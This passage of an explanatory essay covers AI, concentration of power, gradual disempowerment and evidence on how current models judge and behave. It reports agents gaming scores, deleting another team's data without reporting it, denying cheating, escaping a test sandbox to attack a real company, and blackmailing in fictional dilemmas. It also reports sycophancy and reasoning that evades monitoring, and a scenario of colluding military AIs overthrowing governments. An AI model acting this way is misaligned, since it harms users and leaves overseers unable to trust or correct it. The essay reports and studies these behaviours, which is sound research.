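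It could also do so within a single term of office. Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technological change becomes ten or a hundred times faster. Wiblin points out that this would be hard in the United States, where it would probably take a constitutional amendment, and easier in Britain, where Parliament can call an election.

### AI that refuses to join a coup

If AI replaces soldiers, developers could train it to refuse some orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Wiblin proposed that military and police AI should refuse orders to break the law or take part in a coup. Shulman agrees, but he does not think a promise from the manufacturer is enough. He wants several parties to inspect the systems together and any change to their rules to require broad support, such as a supermajority. He compares this with election supervision in the United States, where both main parties have seats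 on the federal commission.

The hardest cases are disputes over what the law is. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president opposed the congress and the courts were divided, until the army chose the winner. An AI army would also have to choose, so its designers need to decide in advance whose orders it will follow. An elected leader could also rewrite the law first to make their orders legal.

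This proposal also conflicts with the view, held by people who fear misaligned goals, that AI should accept correction. An AI that can refuse its commanders might refuse for a bad reason. One way to reduce the conflict is to let the AI decline to act without letting it act against anyone, like a soldier who puts down his rifle rather than join a coup. Such an AI could still do harm by refusing during a real invasion, but it could not seize power based on its own reading of the law.

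As another safeguard, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several companies should work fairly well against secret loyalties, because one company has no reason to build in loyalty to another company's boss. It works less well against faults that all the models share. Cotra, for example, imagines a case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies both have the wrong goals and cooperate to remove both governments.

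In 2024 Shulman thought that few people discussed these rules because they hardly applied to existing systems. AI made soldiers somewhat more effective, but armies did not have automated tanks and planes with robots to maintain them. As long as an army needs willing people, those people can refuse to let a leader replace them with systems that obey only him.

### How people could lose influence without a plot

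People could also lose influence over institutions slowly, without anyone conspiring to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because companies and governments need their work, their taxes and at least some of their consent. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of this influence as AI takes over the work people do for companies and governments.

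Workers receive around 60% of US national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Thousands of people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew coffee because customers have wages to spend. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and businesses have less reason to provide what people want. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors that let AI decide, so even managers who dislike the change might go along with it.

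People may get no early warning from their wages that they are losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before AI has automated every task. People could still live comfortably on investments or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and necessities could become unaffordable even as the economy boomed.

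Similarly, the state could come to need people less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler who cares only about revenue can spend $10 billion on schools. He builds them if educated workers will pay an extra $15 billion in tax, but not if AI does most of the work and the extra tax is only $2 billion. In a democracy, parents could still vote for schools, but only their votes would keep the schools open. Meanwhile, AI policing would make protests easier to predict and stop, and laws drafted by AI might become too complicated for people to use without AI.

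Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to listen less to everyone else. The comparison supports the argument, but Norway shows that the outcome isn't inevitable. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic need that helped to create them.

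Harmful cultural ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. AI could weaken this limit by writing, spreading and responding to ideas with much less human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023, as an early sign. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could then easily slip into the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits anyone.

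### How the losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one kind of influence to protect another could backfire. If people voted to tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance, citizens who once paid for the government would depend on it for their income. Officials could then threaten them with poverty and would have little to fear in return. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend the profits on lobbying and persuading the public that the change is good, and then replace more workers.

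Owning shares offers some protection, but owners can also lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country before the Industrial Revolution but still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

One reason for doubt is that democracies already look after many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners pay relatively little tax and cannot threaten to strike, but they vote, and governments treat them carefully. They also have working children, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose these allies. Their example therefore shows that votes can protect people without jobs, but not that votes alone would be enough.

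*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress will be uninterrupted. Slow change also gives people time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this response, arguing that a country that holds back may fall behind those that do not, so restrictions would need international agreement. They propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI-generated income, and giving people AI delegates that can keep up on their behalf. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

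### Value lock-in

Concentrated control usually ends, because dictators die and their successors may not share their beliefs. Shulman gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking it was terrible in many ways, and would not use violence to hold it together.

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. AI could make this easier by replacing the people who might otherwise change a regime. It could screen every future leader for doubts like Gorbachev's, find opponents before they organise, and keep following a founder's instructions after his death.

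A regime might also lock itself into an ideology by accident. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI advisers weaken people's faith and others strengthen it. The clerics would choose advisers that strengthen it, including for themselves, and then compete to seem the most loyal. Each step would look sensible to them, but they could end up far more extreme than any of them intended. Technologies that alter moods and emotions directly might eventually make their beliefs almost impossible to change.

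Well-intentioned people can also cause lock-in. Bostrom's warning against writing today's values permanently into a powerful machine applies even to a kind ruler or a careful parliament. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change an army's AI would stop a narrow majority from turning it on its opponents, but it would also let slightly more than a third of members keep a bad rule in place forever. No one can show in advance that a locked-in regime would survive every rival, disaster and software fault, but even one that lasted only 300 years would be a catastrophe for the people living under it.

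### A state that is too strong or too weak

Preventing any single group from controlling AI can leave power too dispersed. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. A state that dominates society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that oppresses its citizens, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect them. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States inside the corridor and the Democratic Republic of the Congo where both state and society are weak. It shows China leaving the corridor for despotism after 1949 and Iran doing so after 1979.

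*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country towards either despotism or a state too weak to govern. Governments could become despotic partly because surveillance would become very cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook trivial offences. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when a junction is empty. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 the US road safety regulator had the company remove it. AI that analysed footage from every camera could be as strict with human drivers, and with everyone who had ever broken a minor rule. Bullock and colleagues see one advantage, since strict enforcement would expose bad laws and create pressure to repeal them.

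The state could also become too weak if AI helped people hide money, invent identities and communicate in secret, and if billions of AI agents produced more activity than regulators could follow. Private groups that used AI well might outperform ministries, and citizens might stop seeing why they should obey the ministries.

Wide access to powerful AI prevents a few people from having capabilities that nobody else can match, but it also gives those capabilities to terrorists and fraudsters. Shulman worries about misuse such as bioterrorism, and about dictatorships getting very advanced open models, which anyone can download. A company that could refuse to sell propaganda tools to North Korea cannot take back a model that North Korea has already copied.

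Open models also undermine the plan for AI that refuses illegal orders, because anyone who has the model can retrain it to obey. A company can prevent this by offering its model as an online service, which many people can use but only the company can change. However, this keeps control with the company. Bullock and colleagues suggest restricting the most dangerous capabilities, as governments already do with parts of biotechnology, but somebody would still have to decide who gets permission.

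Wide access might even strengthen the state it was meant to restrain. Cotra points out that if anyone could send an intelligent drone to kill a person anywhere in the world, people might need AI surveillance and police drones to stay safe. Frightened voters could then demand that the state have these powers, which would make a coup easier.

### Courts and citizens with better tools

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes courts that protect rights, independent regulators and competitive markets as what keeps a democracy in the corridor. All of them may be too slow for AI, so Shulman wants judges to be able to review violations very quickly. Courts also need someone to enforce their rulings. If the police are AI systems that obey only the president, even a quick ruling against the president may have no effect. The legal check therefore depends on the rules already built into those systems.

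Bullock and colleagues think AI could also strengthen society's side of the balance. A legislature could consult millions of citizens about a bill and use their answers, instead of relying on whoever attends a hearing. They point to Community Notes on the social network X, where users attach corrections to posts. The system favours notes that people on both the left and the right find helpful, and anyone can inspect its code. AI could also help officials scrutinise people who now escape attention. The US tax agency uses simple software and audits many poor families because their returns are easy to check automatically. More capable AI could work through the complicated returns of the rich.

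These tools would most help citizens who can still punish the wrongdoing they find, whether by voting, striking or refusing to serve. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes will be among the first of these methods to weaken, so people have more power to demand such tools now than they will once AI can do their jobs.

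## Tests of how well current models judge and behave

Citizens would gain little from such tools if the AI models behind them judged badly or misled their users. Researchers can test current models for both problems, so there is some evidence on the first two of the four conditions, good judgement and good goals. The evidence is strongest for forecasting, because researchers can compare forecasts with what later happens.

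### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For each question, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares over all questions. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The score rewards honest uncertainty. In Shulman's example of a policy with a 70% chance of working, the average scores over many such policies would be:

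- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a forecaster who says 70%
- 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 for a supporter who says 100%
- 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 0² = 0.70 for an opponent who says 0%

The main comparison between AI and people is ForecastBench. As Epoch AI explains, it asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. ForecastBench compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments.

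By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future* in 2025, most leading models were beating the public's median forecast. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 points and estimated that models were improving by about 0.015 points a year. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

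AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, Cassi's, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events, so there is less past data to look up.

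The institute sets a demanding human standard by using the median of the superforecasters' answers, which is usually more accurate than most individual answers because some errors cancel. Cassi's system benefits similarly from combining models. AI now seems to match a good group, not just a good individual, on these questions.

But the group gave its answers in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with one old set of human forecasts. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The superforecasters and the newest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In July, the blogger Scott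 Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and would stay ahead for about six months. A few top superforecasters told him they were no longer confident of beating the AI models.

Market questions also come with the current market price, which is already a forecast. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. A council that wants to know who will win a national election may therefore do just as well by checking a betting market. But few markets exist for the questions councils usually face, such as how many families would use a new bus route. A cheap system with a superforecaster's skill would be most useful for such questions.

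Tests on past events deserve more suspicion. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions whose answers were already known. The system could search for information, so it might have found some of the answers. Its developers found leaked answers in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 markets that were still open, but that was too few to show whether its accuracy differed from the market's.

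Even a perfect ForecastBench score would leave much of what a government needs untested. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it, so its first results cover events only weeks ahead, while the effects of a pension reform take decades to appear. The benchmark also grades forecasts, not recommendations.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model that forecasts well can still fail at tasks a child could do. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' scores fell from about 97% to about 86% when a question counted only if all 16 tries at it and its variants were right. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

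The size of the fall gives a clue about the errors. If they were random slips, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right with a probability of only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%.

The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Testers can therefore look for the kinds of question a model gets wrong and avoid using it for those. But asking twice is an unreliable way to catch errors, because a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again. Letting the models reason for longer also helped much less with pictures than with text.

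### Admitting ignorance

Daphne, the cardiologist, began by recognising that she did not understand her patient's symptoms. The closest test for AI measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

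A model with a high guessing rate can still be right in most of the answers it gives. Suppose one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly at six of the other ten. Its guessing rate is 60%, but only about 6% of the answers it gives are wrong. If a second model knows 50 answers and guesses wrongly at five of the other 50, its guessing rate is only 10%, but about 9% of the answers it gives are wrong. Somebody choosing a model as an adviser would need to know both how much it knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

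*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' bluffing about facts to the way developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The Brier score, which is used to grade forecasts, already penalizes false confidence. This may help explain why systems that are as good as superforecasters at stating their uncertainty still bluff about facts.

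These tests use questions with known answers and don't compare models with people. They don't show whether a model would notice that a question has no settled answer, or that it has misunderstood what a town wants from its flood defences.

### Moral advice

Moral dilemmas have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers have mostly measured how good the advice seems to readers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 299 American adults moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher than the people's on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

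*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice on dilemmas from the column as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

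An AI that is now two years old could write moral advice that people liked at least as much as advice from Appiah, a leading ethicist. They may have liked it for its tone, tidiness or tact, and none of them had to live with the consequences of following it. Appiah was also writing for newspaper readers, who expect a column to be enjoyable as well as right.

A model can also give inconsistent advice, which a user who sees only one answer can't detect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias people did not have. Such a model might advise against reporting a colleague if asked "Should I report her?", and against keeping quiet if asked "Should I keep quiet?" Newer models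 may be more consistent.

### Sycophancy

A worse problem with readers' ratings is that people tend to like advice that takes their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them whether or not they are right. The adviser that learned to please officials was hypothetical, but researchers have measured sycophancy in real models and its effects on users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and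 less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

People gave the best ratings to the advice that left them less willing to make peace. This weakens the evidence from the moral advice studies and suggests that real users, like the invented officials, would reward a flattering adviser.

The effect extends to politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the challenging one very biased. If voters judge AI advisers the same way, they may come to see the honest ones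 as biased.

An AI can mislead people without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle, in which players see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and try to work out the rule behind them with feedback from an AI. An ordinary model, with no instruction to flatter, hindered people from discovering the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic. When the AI gave random examples that fit the true rule, people discovered it five times as often.

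To see why, imagine a player who guesses "numbers that go up by two" when the rule is really "numbers that go up". Say that 50 possible sets of numbers fit her guess and 1,000 fit the rule. If she assumes that the examples are a fair sample, each one that fits her guess should make her favour it over the true rule by a further factor of

1,000 / 50 = 20.

After three such examples the factor is 20³ = 8,000, although she has learned nothing. With a fair sample, the first example would have contradicted her guess 95% of the time. A minister who asks a model that tends to agree with her for evidence about her favourite policy is in a similar position, even if every fact it finds is true.

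All of these experiments were short, and they measured attitudes, intentions or success at a puzzle, not what people did over the following months. Friends also take our side, but most people have several, and some of them will disagree.

### Cheating

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out whole tasks on their own, so their conduct matters as well as their advice. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that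 was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
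| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates can differ greatly between models from the same developer, as they do between Google's. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to bring frequent cheating, and developers can apparently reduce it. The table also gives no sign that the strongest models cheat most, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest available, has the lowest rate.

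The exact order near the top means little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can distinguish it from Grok 4.7 but perhaps not from Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers. Such counts can also miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own figures on cheating reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

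Models have done worse on other tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 caused real damage when they got out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

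The tracker has no human comparison, so it can't show whether these agents are more honest than the average employee. A low rate is evidence of good habits, which are most of what an employer can check in a person. It is weaker evidence of good goals, because the adviser that foresaw officials' checks could have scored just as well.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can train a model for the situations they think of, but an AI advising a government will meet many others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what helps good behaviour carry over to new situations. They worked mostly on two older models, using fictional dilemmas in which the AI could get its way by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of runs.

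| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on *their* ethical dilemmas | close to zero |

The result in the last row is surprising because the AI in those training examples only gave advice to a person who was tempted to break a rule. The training still changed what the model did when it had an incentive to break a rule itself, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the most effective training on similar dilemmas. It also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit. Training directly on cases like the test lowered the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect.

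The quality of the reasoning in the advice examples mattered a great deal. A model wrote each answer and then revised it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This is some of the best evidence that skill in moral reasoning and good conduct can go together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that could pass an ethics exam without its answers affecting what it did, but here training models to give ethical advice did affect their conduct. The effect may have been shallow, since after the training on documents the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believed and what they themselves believed.

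Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

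Both accounts can be true, because Lindsey describes what often happens and Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts. Their paper also includes failures like those Lindsey describes. Most of Claude 4's training in good behaviour used ordinary chats, which was enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to situations where the model could use tools and act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anybody in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

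A likely explanation is that many lessons fit the same examples. An AI that sees 10,000 refusals to blackmail an engineer could learn not to harm people for its own ends, or only to be careful with emails about engineers. Explaining the reasons for refusing rules out some narrower lessons, though Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why their methods work. Bad lessons can spread in the same way. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

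Knowing the problem in advance also helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The work depended on having a benchmark for each failure, and researchers can't write a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of.

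Unexpected failures may be getting harder to find. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. His team is therefore working on ways to directly inspect what happens inside a model.

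Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who studies these failures, still thinks quite well of today's models. He wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he would probably choose the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, though he thought it a close call. He remained very worried about future systems. His preference is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and his employer makes the model.

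### Parts of wisdom without a good test

Knowing what one doesn't know is the best-tested part of wisdom. Most other parts have either an indirect test or no widely used test.

| Part of wisdom | Closest existing test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Guessing rates and forecasting scores | Questions that have no settled answer |
| Imagining how events could go | Forecasting scores | Outcomes that nobody has listed, and policies that nobody adopts |
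| Seeking other perspectives | None in wide use | Whether a model finds out who else is affected before it advises |
| Balancing interests | Readers' ratings of moral advice | Whether the advice is any good |
| Deferring to people who know better | Sycophancy tests, which catch deference to people who are wrong | Whether a model gives way to the right person |
| Concern for others | Cheating rates and fictional dilemmas | Conduct when the stakes are real and nobody is checking |

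Some of these gaps look fixable. To test deference, researchers could write pairs of cases like Daphne's. In one case of each pair, the junior colleague disagrees because he knows the patient's history, and in the other he disagrees just as a matter of confidence. A wise adviser would give way only in the first case, while a sycophantic one would give way in both and a stubborn one in neither.

Balancing interests is much harder to test. Researchers could randomly assign people with a family quarrel to advice from a model or from an ethicist, and compare how the families were getting on a year later. That would at least expose advice that only sounded good. They could not do the same for a dam that would flood a village, because there is only one valley and nothing to compare it with. The people who gained electricity and those who lost their homes would also probably still disagree about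 whether the advice had been wise.

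## Experiments on people deliberating with AI

The people who would gain electricity from the dam and the people who would lose their homes could also try to decide together, with AI helping them talk instead of telling them what to do. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before deciding. Researchers have tested whether AI helps groups agree, understand each other or find the right answer. Most experiments measure only one of these, and a group can achieve one without the others.

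### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiments use the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He thought rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain.

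The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to each other. They deal only with the machine, which works like a mediator visiting each side in a separate room. A question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements on behalf of the whole group.
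3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The machine holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The people rank those drafts themselves, and one wins.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements. The people rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

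People who rank the options can find compromises that they would miss in an ordinary vote. Suppose two of five people want votes at 16 in all elections, two want to keep the age at 18, and one wants to try 16 in local elections first. If each person had one vote, the local trial would come last. But each camp prefers the trial to the other camp's position, so it beats each of the other options by three to two in a head-to-head comparison, and it wins.

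This works only when neither camp has a majority. If three of the five firmly wanted votes at 16, their statement would win every comparison. Only the way the machine writes and revises the statements could then protect the other two.

### What the machine changed

In one experiment, 75 groups had a sixth member who acted as a human mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. These mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead, though the machine took only seconds to write it and the humans took several minutes. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105. People tend to like longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

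The comparison with human mediators left out the critiques, which seem to matter. In other groups, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. They also preferred it to revisions by a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques, so they weren't simply favouring the most recent statement.

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

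Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this effect. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups ended as divided as they began. But people also moved closer together when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation may explain the effect more than AI does. None of the comparison groups simply talked, so the experiments can't show whether the AI mediator does better than an ordinary conversation.

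Minorities influenced the machine's statements at least in proportion to their share of the group, on average. The researchers used software to rate each text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal, then estimated how much each side had influenced the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 36%. Even so, people's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

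Most participants came from a website for paid online tasks, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. This online citizens' assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and its groups also became less divided. On five of its nine questions, views seemed to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

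Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not. The machine also does not check facts, so if five people share a false belief about prisons, it can write a well-worded statement that repeats the error.

### Agreement without understanding

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who never meet are not really deliberating. He argues that trust and empathy grow partly out of the friction that the machine removes. The experiments did not measure whether people came to respect or understand their opponents more, so he thinks the machine may create only an illusion of consensus. For example, villagers and planners might all endorse a statement that any dam must treat the village fairly, but still disagree about whether to build one.

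The machine's developers accept much of this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that people may need to trust each other to carry out what they have agreed, and that nobody has tested whether agreements reached through the machine last. They also see advantages in keeping people apart, since people may be more candid when they don't have to face each other. A statement of exactly where a group disagrees can be useful in itself, because the group can use it to decide what to negotiate about or vote on. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but a test of whether they could explain an opponent's case would be stronger evidence.

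Other researchers have come closer to measuring understanding. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, ran a small trial in which 44 students drafted policies and AI predicted how 90 people would respond to them. Students who could also hear recordings of those people explaining their views reported more perspective-taking than students who saw only the predicted level of support.

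The Habermas Machine changed some people's positions even though they had no contact with each other, while Argyle's assistant improved relations between people without changing anyone's position. The first effect may be more useful to a town that has to vote on a dam next month, and the second to neighbours who have to live together after the vote.

It is also unclear whether the method would work with large groups. Public consultation over who should receive donated kidneys in the United States produced a widely praised formula but took 20 years, so a machine that could do the same work in weeks, with thousands of people, would be valuable. Tessler and colleagues have so far tested theirs on groups of no more than five, and they warn that a statement written for 1,000 people might be bland or include opinions that nobody had expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables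 of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. People could check the statement at every level.

They also worry that participants will misstate their views to shift the result in their favor. This would be much more tempting if a real decision about a dam depended on the result.

### An AI chair and real money

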